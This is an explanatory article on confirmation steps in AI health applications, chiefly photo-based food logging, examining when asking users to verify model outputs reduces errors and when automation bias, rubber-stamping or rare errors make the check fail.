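# Human-in-the-loop confirmation in AI health applications: when asking users to verify model outputs helps and when it fails

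## What a confirmation step is and what it is meant to achieve

Many health applications include a confirmation step, the point at which a patient or clinician must accept, change or reject a machine-learning model's output before the application uses it. The model may have used a person's data to name the foods on a plate, total the carbohydrate in a meal, suggest a diagnosis or draft a reply to a patient. Engineers and lawyers call the person who makes this decision a "human in the loop".

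### One lunch, from photograph to advice

Suppose a woman who logs her meals on her phone photographs her lunch tray, which holds chicken breast, white rice, courgettes fried in a tablespoon of oil, and a glass of unsweetened almond milk.

The application has to turn that picture into a list of foods and amounts. *Navigating next-gen nutrition care using artificial intelligence-assisted dietary assessment tools* (Phalle and Gokhale, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which software prepares the image, divides it into regions, assigns a food to each region, estimates volumes, and looks up the nutrients in a database. In newer systems, a single large model that takes in both images and text does much of this work, but the database lookup remains. The prototype in *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses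 a pipeline that matches each food to a code in a US government table of 5,624 foods. The code and the weight together determine the nutrient values.

Suppose the list comes back as 120 g of chicken breast, 150 g of cooked white rice, 100 g of courgettes and 183 g of whole milk. If the database puts rice at 28 g of carbohydrate per 100 g, the rice contributes 150 × 0.28 = 42 g. The milk adds about 9 g and the courgettes about 3 g, for a total of 54 g. But she served herself 240 g of rice, which has 67 g of carbohydrate, and the milk was almond milk, which has about 1 g, so the true total is about 71 g. The list also omits the oil, which adds about 120 kcal.

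A better model might not have fixed this. Whole milk and almond milk look similar in a glass, oil soaks into food, and a flat picture gives little information about depth. A dietitian interviewed for *SnappyMeal* (Bakar, Englhardt and colleagues, 2025) said of portions, "I can't tell how big the plate is in the image". The woman who cooked the lunch knows about the milk and the oil without having to think.

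MacroFactor's *AI Food Logging*, a help page for a commercial nutrition app, describes a typical confirmation screen, with a "plate" of editable entries, estimated servings and a "Log Foods" button. When the user presses the button, the app saves the list as a record, which is then used for daily totals, charts and advice. The advice may come from another person. In the Japanese research app described in *FoodLogAthl-218* (2025), users can share their records with a registered dietitian, who reviews them and sends back guidance. An error the user misses can therefore reach someone who never saw the confirmation screen.

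The word "must" in the definition excludes a food diary that saves the list automatically and lets the user edit it afterwards. An empty field for the user to fill in isn't a confirmation step either. Dexcom's help page *How do I log a photo of my meal or activity?* describes a glucose-monitor app in which AI identifies the ingredients and writes a meal description, and the user can add details such as carbohydrates. A user who types in the carbohydrates is supplying that number herself, so she has no model output to check.

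### The forms the step takes

One-tap acceptance is the form of confirmation that takes the least effort. The user glances at a four-line list, presses a button and eats. The tap takes a second whether or not she has read the list. MyFitnessPal promotes both verification and speed when it advertises that users of its camera feature can "verify and log it in no time flat".

She might instead choose from a list of suggestions. In Liu and colleagues' prototype, four automated reviewers propose alternative foods, possible missing foods, likely fats and sauces, and other portion sizes. She would see almond milk among the suggestions and tap it. Recognising the right answer is easier than composing it, and a prompt about added fat could remind her of the oil. But if the right answer isn't on the list, she could easily tap the closest wrong one.

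Editing fields gives her more freedom but takes more work. To fix the milk, she searches the database, picks one almond milk from several, selects a unit and enters an amount. FoodLog Athl does not accept free-text dish names. Users select from about 1,400 common Japanese meals and some 140,000 other items, which keeps the nutritional analysis consistent. Liu and colleagues describe this burden as translation. The user already knows what is wrong but still has to express it in the database's terms.

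Describing the correction in words moves the translation to the model. She types or says that the milk was unsweetened almond milk, and the software regenerates the record. In Liu and colleagues' own walkthrough, 183 g of whole milk becomes 183 g of unsweetened almond milk, with new energy and nutrient values. The catch is that regeneration can also alter lines she never mentioned, so she has a second output to check after correcting the first. (Their prototype keeps a "View original" control for this reason.)

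If she corrects only the milk, whichever way she does it, the carbohydrate total drops from 54 g to 46 g. This is further from the true 71 g because the milk error had been offsetting part of the rice error. Her correction is right and makes the itemized record more accurate, but anyone using the total is worse off.

Deciding first means that the user records a judgement before seeing the model's output. She would enter "chicken, a cup and a half of rice, courgettes fried in oil, almond milk" before the application displayed its own list beside hers. The milk, the rice and the oil would show up as disagreements. This design is a type of cognitive forcing function. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes these functions as interrupting automatic acceptance, either by withholding information or by requiring a prior commitment. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution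 Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. The drawback in the lunch example is that she would have to write the diary entry that the photograph was supposed to spare her.

Selective asking requests confirmation only for outputs that are likely to be wrong or would be harmful if wrong. In a food log, most meals would go straight into the record, and the user would see a question only when an entry looked doubtful. This requires some measure of how uncertain each output is. In one prompt from *Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets* (2026), a model estimates the grams of each food in a photograph and adds a confidence score from 0 to 100, representing the probability that the total is within 50 g of the true weight. Any filtering happens outside the model. *From Critic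 to Confidence* (2026) uses a similar prompt for written meal descriptions, in which the model returns total carbohydrate and a confidence between 0 and 1. An application could accept estimates above a chosen confidence threshold and ask the user to confirm the rest.

What the score measures then determines which questions she sees. A glass of almond milk weighs about as much as a glass of whole milk, so a score based on weight could be rightly high even when the model has identified the wrong milk. *Receiver-Conditioned Clarification for Multi-Agent Food Assistance* (2026), on software that refers people to food pantries, suggests instead asking when the decision depends on something only the user knows. By that test, the app would ask about the milk however confident the model is. Real designs are often only partly selective. In the SnappyMeal app, the model checks whether it has enough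 information and asks further questions if it does not, but by default it asks at least one question about every new log.

### Three purposes, which can come apart

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that policymakers who want a human in an automated process rarely specify what that person is meant to do. The paper lists nine possible roles. Three of them matter most in health applications.

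The obvious purpose of a confirmation step is accuracy. Crootof and colleagues take this to include both correcting errors and adapting a generally sound output to an unusual case. Their medical example is a risk calculation that assumes blood transfusions are available, applied to a patient who refuses them on religious grounds. For someone with diabetes, an accurate food record is only a means to glucose control. A standard measure of that control is time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L. A confirmation step could improve the record without changing time in range.

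A confirmation step is also meant to support the user's autonomy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe autonomy as the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them, which requires motives that are one's own, the freedom to act, and enough understanding to do both. Crootof and colleagues treat self-determination as part of human dignity, mostly in the context of decisions that an official or an algorithm makes about someone else. The woman with the lunch is in an unusual position because she is both the human in the loop and the person the record describes. Whether a button protects her autonomy is disputed, but she at least has a say in what her record contains.

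The remaining purpose is to have a person who answers for the result. Crootof and colleagues argue that a human might fairly bear responsibility for the final decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it, but that someone without those things can end up bearing it anyway. They borrow the phrase "liability sponge" for a person who is blamed for an outcome they didn't really control.

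A confirmation step can easily serve one of these purposes and fail another. If the application found almond milk on her grocery receipt and changed the entry without telling her, the record would be more accurate, but she would have had no part in correcting it. If she could edit every field but tracked only protein, she might delete the rice because she doesn't care about it. She would be exercising control over her record while making it less accurate. Small print under the button that makes the user responsible for all entries would make her answerable for the 54 g without giving her any means of weighing the rice. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop play a "stand-in role", where their presence serves as proof that somebody did something.

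### How a check goes wrong

The best-known failure is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking for oneself, even when the output is wrong. The woman shows it if she remembers scooping out a cup and a half of rice but still accepts 150 g because she assumes the software measured it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, takes a slightly more precise definition from earlier psychological work, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

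This tendency produces two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when a doctor cancels a needed drug because the prescribing software raised a false alert. An error of omission is missing a problem that the system did not flag, as when the same doctor signs a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared. The pairing of false and missing alerts comes from *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. At lunch, accepting the whole milk is an error of commission and overlooking the oil is an error of omission. The oil is harder to catch because the screen shows no entry for her to reject, so she has to notice that it is missing.

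Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them, so the approval is no evidence that they are correct. A physician who releases forty drafted replies to patients without opening any of them is rubber-stamping, even if all forty happen to be fine. Users can do this without trusting the app, since a tired user who thinks it is mediocre can approve its outputs as quickly as one who admires it. For clinicians, responsibility is a further concern. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* treats both errors of commission and errors of omission as an improper transfer of responsibility from clinical judgement to the algorithm, which defeats the purpose of having a clinician sign.

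Careful approval and rubber-stamping look the same from the outside. As Liu and colleagues note, a user's acceptance does not by itself establish that the saved record is accurate. Researchers therefore need several measures, which the lunch example can illustrate. The model returned four lines, of which the chicken and courgettes were right and the rice and milk were wrong. If the user corrects only the milk, her acceptance rate, the share of all outputs left unchanged, is three in four. Her detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that she notices are wrong, is one in two if she missed the error in the rice. Neither rate counts the missing oil. If she had also raised the chicken from 120 g to 200 g, that would have been a false correction, a change that turns a right output into a wrong one. Whether the check lowers the error rate depends on the balance between detection and false correction.

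An acceptance rate alone is nearly useless for judging a confirmation step, because it will be high whether the model is excellent or the model is poor and nobody is checking its outputs. To distinguish these cases, researchers use seeded errors, which are wrong outputs inserted on purpose so that they know exactly how many there were to catch.

### Confirming one's own lunch and signing off a diagnosis

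The woman at lunch is a lay user, meaning a patient or member of the public who uses a health application without clinical training. For some questions, she is a far stronger check than a doctor. She poured the milk, so she knows things that neither a model nor a professor of nutrition could recover from the photograph.

A clinician signing off a suggested diagnosis is often looking at the same scan or notes that the model processed. The clinician contributes mostly skill in interpretation, along with whatever they learned from talking to and examining the patient. If the model's reading is wrong, the clinician has to reach a better one from largely the same evidence, sometimes without learning for weeks which was right. The clinician also holds a licence and owes duties to someone else, so the signature carries weight with the patient and in court. A user who confirms a record of her own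 meal binds only herself, and any harm from an error affects her own health first.

US device law also distinguishes health professionals from patients and caregivers, though on different grounds. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains when software that makes recommendations to health professionals is not legally a medical device. Among other conditions, the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently and not rely primarily on the software. The FDA does not think urgent decisions meet that condition, because they leave too little time for review. Software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers counts as a device, although under separate policies the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some software functions. The legal test concerns the ability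 to judge medical advice, not knowledge of facts such as what someone drank.

The eater's advantage over the model also doesn't extend to everything on her screen. She is the best available authority on which milk it was and whether the courgettes were fried. She has a rough impression of the rice's weight, which may or may not be better than the model's estimate. She may have no way to judge whether 54 g is the right carbohydrate total, unless she has learned to count carbohydrates, as many people who inject insulin have. With a single "Looks right?" under the list, she confirms all of these with one tap, however well she can judge each one.

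## When a check lowers the error rate

A confirmation step improves accuracy only if the user corrects more errors than she introduces. That depends on the model's error rate, *e*, the user's detection rate, *d*, her repair rate, *r*, and her false-correction rate, *f*. The repair rate is the chance that an error she notices gets corrected, and the false-correction rate is the share of correct outputs that she changes into wrong ones.

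### Repairs and damage

The user notices and repairs a fraction *d* × *r* of the wrong outputs, so *e*(1 − *dr*) of all outputs stay wrong. She also spoils a fraction *f* of the outputs that were right, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. Together:

error rate after checking = *e*(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without the check, the error rate would be *e*. The check therefore helps only if *e* × *d* × *r* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, which is true when *e* is above *f*/(*dr* + *f*). Below that break-even error rate, the user makes the record worse.

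The table shows the results of three checks on 1,000 outputs. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study. In all three checks, the user corrects 80% of the errors she notices and makes 3% of the correct outputs wrong.

| Out of 1,000 outputs | *e* = 0.20, *d* = 0.6 | *e* = 0.02, *d* = 0.6 | *e* = 0.02, *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the check | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors repaired | 96 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
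| Right outputs spoiled | 24 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| Wrong after the check | 128 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| Break-even error rate | 5.9% | 5.9% | 11.1% |

With the weaker model, checking cuts the error rate from 20% to 12.8%. With the better model and a less attentive user, it raises the error rate from 2% to about 4.5%. Most of that increase would occur even if the user still noticed 60% of the errors. The rate would then rise to 4.0%, because 1,000 outputs contain only 20 errors to fix and 980 right outputs to spoil. Even a user who caught and repaired every error would end at 2.9%. The same check can therefore become harmful when the model improves. To break even in the last column, the user would have to spoil no more than about one right output in 200.

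Detection rates can be as low as 0.3. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a planted-error study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. Researchers measure false corrections less often. In *EduPanel* (2026), an experiment with software that rates teaching videos, experts objected to 44% of planted errors and 10% of right outputs. If they had changed every output they objected to, and fixed each one that was wrong, the break-even error rate would have been 0.10/0.54, or about 19%. But objecting to an output is different from changing a rating, and the experts revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the software was wrong and 17% where it was right.

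Telling users to be more suspicious tends to raise both *d* and *f*. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, discusses an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people received advice from a model and predicted whether students would pass a class. The designs that made people less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice, so overall accuracy barely changed. Participants did no better than the model alone, even though they could see three facts that the model lacked, including the students' study hours.

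The formula counts all errors equally. A check that catches one dangerous carbohydrate error but introduces five trivial vegetable errors raises the error rate, yet it may still be worth having. The four quantities also differ from line to line on the same screen. For the woman at lunch, *f* is close to zero for the milk but not for the weight of the rice.

### Who is better without the other

The most direct evidence on whether people improve a model's answers comes from experiments that test the person alone, the model alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output, as in a confirmation step.

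One of the experiments allows an especially clean comparison because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate model for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the model alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the model 69%. At classifying birds, the model alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the model 90%. The model's error rate, *e*, was therefore 27% in both tasks, but adding human judgement raised the error rate to 31% for the reviews and cut it to 10% for the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the model.

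The pooled results, given as Hedges' *g* (a difference in standard deviations), follow the same pattern. Combinations of a person and a model did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the model (0.46), but did worse than the model alone when the model was better (−0.54). Tasks in which people chose from fixed options showed a loss (−0.27), while tasks in which they created something, such as a text, showed a small gain that could be chance (0.19). Approving a food label is more like choosing from fixed options, and editing a drafted reply is more like creating a text.

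Newer evidence on generative AI is similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because fewer than one in ten included the model working alone. A health app trial that only compares users with and without AI can't show that users improved on the model's results, even if it shows that the model helped them.

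The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The earlier review included only three such experiments. In a food log, the model might estimate the grams while the user answers a question about the milk. The finding is exploratory, though, and the team audited only small samples of the agents' work. In both analyses, results varied so widely between experiments that the averages can't predict how a particular app will perform.

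### When errors become rare

In the table, detection fell from 0.6 to 0.3 as the model improved. Research on visual search gives some reason to expect this, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect).

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working breast-screening service miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. Six of the fourteen radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer. The service missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, while the six readers missed 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Prevalence wasn't the only difference, since the readers knew that the laboratory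 session was a study, but one would expect that knowledge to make them less careful. Lay people show the effect too. In a phone game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

None of these studies tested people checking a model's food list, so applying them to one is an inference. It is also unclear whether rarity would make a check worse overall. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (*g* = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication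 bias may inflate the average. A reluctant user should make fewer false corrections as well as catch fewer errors. The last column of the table, which halves *d* and leaves *f* unchanged, may therefore be too pessimistic. But *f* would have to fall from 3% to about 0.5% for that check to lower the error rate. In Evans and colleagues' study, false positives fell only from 27% to 20%, a difference that could be due to chance.

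Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, but someone logging lunch seldom gets that feedback. In some categorisation experiments without feedback, people shifted the other way, counting more borderline cases as targets once real ones became scarce. A user with a very accurate food model might likewise start changing entries that were correct.

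People also miss errors because of lapses in attention and misplaced trust. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes the loss of vigilance during long monitoring from complacency, which is uncritical reliance on a system that rarely fails. Logging a lunch takes seconds, so complacency built up over months is probably the bigger risk there. A clinician working through a long queue of drafts faces both risks. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

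Paying less attention can also be a reasonable choice. The benefit of checking is roughly *e* × *d* × *r* times the harm that a repair prevents. If the model makes a tenth as many errors, checking has a tenth of the benefit but takes the same effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model of this trade-off and a test in which 181 hired recruiters reviewed 44 résumés. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary, recruiters with the higher-quality AI were less accurate and spent less time on the résumés than those with the lower-quality AI. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a related result by Bastani and Cachon, in which the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. That result concerns paid reviewers, whereas patients check their own meals without pay.

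Experience may not make users more sceptical of a model's outputs. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were wrong. In the first experiment, 70% of patients with either label recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each outcome straight after deciding, but generally kept trusting the labels.

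A second reviewer helps only if they don't make the same errors as the first. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed students' attempts to identify cancerous blood cells. When one cell in ten was cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority vote of seven answers raised the miss rate further, because majority voting amplifies errors that most people make.

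### Estimates in grams

An estimate of portion weight in grams is rarely exactly right, so counting right and wrong outputs isn't much use. The important measure is how far the final number is from the true weight.

Suppose the model estimates that a bowl holds 200 g of rice, and the woman who served it estimates 240 g. Assume that neither tends to be too high or too low, that their errors are unrelated, and that the standard error, roughly the typical size of an error, is 20 g for the model and 30 g for her. The best way to combine the estimates is to weight each by one over its squared standard error. The weights are then proportional to 1/400 for the model and 1/900 for her, or about 69% and 31%, and the combined estimate is about 212 g. Its standard error is the square root of 1/(1/400 + 1/900), or about 16.6 g, which is lower than that of either estimate alone. Even a plain average would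 have a lower standard error than either, at about 18.0 g.

An ordinary edit field does neither. If she types 240, the application discards the model's figure and keeps hers, which has a standard error of 30 g. Her entry makes the record less reliable, even though it contains useful information about the rice.

The gain from combining the estimates also depends on their errors being unrelated. Anchoring, the tendency to adjust from a number one has already seen, makes the errors more alike. If she sees 200 g before thinking about the bowl, her own figure will probably be too low whenever the model's is. Suppose her standard error stays at 30 g. With a correlation of one third between the errors, the best possible combination has a standard error of 18.9 g. At two thirds it is 20 g, the same as the model's, so the best weight for her estimate is zero. An application that kept the 69/31 split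 would then have a standard error of about 21 g, slightly worse than the model alone.

Collins objects to calling all of this a bias. Starting from a good estimate is sensible, and he argues that people more often move too far from it than not far enough. The rice example partly supports him. If she has an independent memory of the bowl and moves 31% of the way from 200 g towards 240 g, she enters 212 g, which is the optimally weighted average of the two. If she moves more than about 62% of the way, her entry has a larger standard error than the original 200 g. Collins also reanalysed data from a 2018 forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues and found that, among people who chose to use a statistical model and could change ten of its estimates, the changes increased the average error.

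### What a question costs

Even a check that improves the record may not justify the interruption. If *L* is the harm from a wrong record and *c* is the burden of a question, in the same units, asking is worthwhile only if *L* × [*edr* − (1 − *e*)*f*] is greater than *c*. With the weaker model in the table, the bracket is 0.072, so the harm from a wrong record has to be at least 14 times the burden of a question. In the other two columns the bracket is negative, so asking does harm even if *c* is zero.

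*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), the classic paper on when software should ask, describes LookOut, a program that read a user's e-mail and offered to schedule appointments. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then acted, asked or did nothing, depending on which option had the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

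The rule adapts easily to a food log. Let *p* be the probability that an entry is right, and take these illustrative utilities:

| | Entry is right | Entry is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Save without asking | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Leave the entry blank | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Saving has an expected utility of *p*, asking has 0.6 + 0.3*p*, and leaving a blank has 0.7 − 0.4*p*. Asking becomes better than leaving a blank at *p* = 1/7 (about 14%), and saving becomes better than asking at *p* = 6/7 (about 86%). The application should therefore leave the entry blank below the first threshold, ask between the two, and save without asking above the second. These thresholds depend on the stakes: if a wrong entry could lead to a bad insulin dose, the 0 in the top row might become −9, and the application should then save without asking only if it is at least about 99% sure.

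LookOut asked users what they wanted, which they knew, whereas a food log may ask about amounts they can't judge. The 0.6 for asking about a wrong entry depends on the user often correcting it. That's a reasonable expectation for the milk, but if she can't judge the weight of rice, she will probably approve the wrong figure, and asking is then hardly better than saving it silently. A model's uncertainty is a reason to ask only if the user is likely to know better. Horvitz's rule also treats each decision separately. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to software that carries out many steps, where an early mistake can spoil the later ones.

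### Measuring whether anyone is checking

A developer needs to know *d* and *f* to use any of these rules. An application can record the acceptance rate without extra work, but the developer can't determine either value from it.

Two users can accept the same share of a model's entries and end up with different error rates. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, a user who notices and changes half of the errors and leaves every right entry alone accepts 95% of the entries. So does a user who changes one entry in twenty at random without reading any of them. If each repairs 80% of the errors they change, the first user's record ends up with 6% of entries wrong and the second's with about 14%.

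The two users differ in how often they accept wrong entries compared with right ones. The first accepts 50% of wrong entries and 100% of right ones, while the second accepts 95% of both. Before the check, an entry has a 90% chance of being right. The first user's approval raises that chance to 94.7%, but the second user's approval leaves it at 90%. Accepting right and wrong entries at the same rate indicates rubber-stamping, whatever the overall acceptance rate.

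The comparison requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and a good model produces few errors. At an error rate of 2%, 1,000 entries contain about 20 errors. If users catch 6 of them, the measured detection rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 50%. Deliberately inserting errors provides more cases with known answers.

But seeding can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Mixing in 50 extra displays with known targets, and telling the students afterwards where the target was, also raised detection in the ordinary displays. A company that seeds errors often may therefore overestimate how well users do on days without seeded errors. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the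 benefit depended on how often the extra displays contained the same kind. This is one reason seeded errors should resemble real ones. Another is that obvious errors inflate the detection rate. Users would easily notice a banana added to a tray of chicken and rice, but that would not show how often they notice an error involving almond milk.

Some organisations use seeding to improve performance as well as measure it. Many countries require airport scanners to project fake weapons into images of passengers' bags, and screeners get immediate feedback when they spot one. Epping and colleagues found a similar benefit on a medical image-labelling platform, where workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the known-answer images contained them, rather than a fifth. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which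 bursts of frequent targets raised detection but also false alarms, which in a food log would mean more false corrections.

Seeded errors in a health application also have to be harmless. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted mammograms fictitious names, kept them out of the official reporting system, and told a radiologist that a case was a test only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. A carbohydrate app would instead have to act when the user misses the error, withdrawing the false figure as soon as she approves it and before she doses insulin on it.

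## Correcting foods, ingredients and portions in a photographed meal

Users can improve a photographed food record when they know something the model couldn't get from the picture. They usually do after a home-cooked lunch, but they know much more about some entries than others.

### What the photo leaves out

A model can miss an ingredient because the photo doesn't show it or because the model doesn't recognise it. *FAM-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can judge if a dish suits someone's health condition, measured both problems. Where the right answer was "not recommended", the photos showed only 43.1% of the foods that decided it. When asked to list the ingredients, the models named 70.0% of the visible ones. A better model can recognise more of the visible ingredients, but it can't make the photo show more of them.

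Some foods are hard to tell apart in a photo. The Japanese health app CALO mama can tell coffee with milk from black coffee by its colour, but it may mistake diet cola for sugared cola, or low-fat yoghurt for full-fat, according to *Nutrient and Food Group Prediction as Orchestrated by an Automated Image Recognition* (Sasaki, Sato and colleagues, 2022). Other ingredients are hidden inside the food, such as the filling of a dumpling or the butter in mashed potato. Cooking also changes food in ways that the finished dish doesn't reveal, so *V-Nutri* (2026) adds frames from a video of the cooking.

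Someone who cooked the meal knows what yoghurt, filling and oil went into it, but someone who ate in a canteen has tasted the filling and can only guess at the oil. On portions, Liu and colleagues say only that the eater may know "approximately how much food was served".

The user also knows what she left on the plate, which a photo taken before the meal can't show. Li (2026), in *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error*, tested eight current general-purpose models on 802 meals from an Australian feeding trial that weighed all the food before and after eating. Participants left an average of 103 kcal per meal. From the "before" photo alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated the energy served by an average of 104 kcal, so its average estimate nearly matched the energy eaten. Correcting only the portions served would have raised that average above what people ate.

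Li also found that the models' estimates were biased towards a typical meal. They overestimated days of light eating and underestimated days of heavy eating, with the percentage error falling by 11 to 22 points for each doubling of true intake. On a sample of 100 meals, a higher reasoning setting changed the error by less than one percentage point for seven of the eight models. The eater's corrections are therefore probably most useful when the meal is unusual, such as a double helping or a curry made with half the usual oil.

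### CALO mama before and after correction

Sasaki and colleagues compared the app's estimates for the same meals before and after people corrected them, so their results show directly what the corrections changed. Cooks prepared 120 meals, most with four to six dishes. They started from standard recipes but could add or leave out ingredients, and dietitians watched and recorded the contents. Twenty research staff who hadn't seen the cooking then photographed the meals, saved the app's automatic estimate, and corrected it by eye. The recognition system chooses from 215 standard items, whereas the staff could search a list of about 150,000. Four people recorded each meal, and the researchers averaged their entries.

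| Average per meal | Dietitians' record | App alone | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (kcal) | 562 | 505 | 571 |
| Protein (g) | 23.1 | 19.5 | 22.6 |
| Fat (g) | 18.6 | 16.7 | 19.1 |
| Carbohydrate (g) | 68.9 | 64.6 | 70.4 |
| Total weight (g) | 524 | 521 | 572 |
| Vegetables (g) | 88.8 | 84.0 | 100.1 |
| Meat (g) | 30.8 | 18.9 | 24.8 |
| Fruit (g) | 21.8 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Sweets and cakes (g) | 7.8 | 24.3 | 19.0 |

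Correction changed the average energy error from −57 kcal to +9 kcal. Afterward, 29 of 30 nutrients matched the dietitians' record, up from 11, and 10 of 15 food groups matched, up from 4. The staff recovered about half of the missing meat and removed about a third of the sweets and cakes that the app had wrongly added, but the fruit shortfall stayed the same.

Total weight, vegetables and vitamin C matched the real meals before correction but were too high after it. Total weight went from 4 g too low to 48 g too high. Judging by the averages, the energy estimate probably became accurate because two errors nearly cancelled. The staff's corrected version had about 9% too much food but about 7% too little energy per gram (1.00 kcal, compared with 1.07 in the real meals and 0.97 in the app's version).

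"Matched" here means only that the difference between the averages wasn't statistically significant. Vitamin D counted as a match before correction even though the app's average was a quarter too low, because the amounts varied so much between meals.

The averages also don't show the errors in individual meals. An average error of 9 kcal over 120 meals, with the reported p-value of 0.40, implies that the errors had a standard deviation of roughly 115 kcal. If the errors were normally distributed, about a third of the corrected meals were off by more than that amount, which is about a fifth of an average meal. An individual user's entries would probably vary more, since these were averages of four people's entries. The same calculation for the app's uncorrected weights gives a standard deviation of over 100 g, so the accurate average of 521 g didn't mean that the app estimated each meal's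 weight accurately. The averages can't show whether correction reduced this variation, or how many correct entries the staff made wrong.

It is also unclear how well the result applies to people logging their own food. The company that makes CALO mama recruited the staff, who had neither cooked nor tasted the meals and could correct each one only once. Sasaki and colleagues expect better corrections from users who know the app and correct their records after eating. That is plausible for the yoghurt and the filling. But the staff were there to check meals, while someone at lunch may confirm the app's output without checking it. This study can't show whether users' better knowledge of their food outweighs their weaker motive to correct the record.

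The study by Sunto, Aizawa and colleagues (2026), *Agreement Between an Artificial Intelligence-Based Meal Image Recognition System*, comes closer to ordinary use. For ten days, 36 university students recorded their own diets with FoodLog Athl, the app that lets users share records with a dietitian. But the students also kept a weighed food record at the same time, which made them unusually able to correct the app's portion estimates.

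### Right names, wrong portions

A small American experiment separated these two kinds of correction more clearly. *Validity of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Application to Identify Foods* (Lozano, Canty and colleagues, 2023) had 24 adults log two meals each with Openfit, a commercial app that scanned food in a short video. A research kitchen had weighed the food, but participants weren't told the amounts. They first recorded the app's automatic result, then changed any food name or portion they thought was wrong. They didn't eat the meals, but place cards named each food, so they knew much of what an eater normally would.

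With that help, they were very good at fixing names, and the share of foods with exactly the right database code rose from 46% to 87%. Exact matches rose from 3 to 35 of the 38 fats, oils and salad dressings, and from 0 to 30 of the 37 drinks and sweets. A user with a place card can tell whether a clear cup holds Diet Coke or Coca-Cola, which a photo doesn't show. The average energy recorded for the drinks and sweets fell from 314 kcal to 66 kcal, against a true value of 78 kcal.

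Users were less successful at correcting portions. With drinks excluded, the app's energy estimates were 16% too high on average before correction and 42% too high after it. The largest error for a single food was for wild rice. Users named it correctly, but their estimate was off by 406%, compared with 23% for the app's. Without the chicken meal, which had by far the largest error after correction, the averages before and after correction were about the same, both nearly 20% too high.

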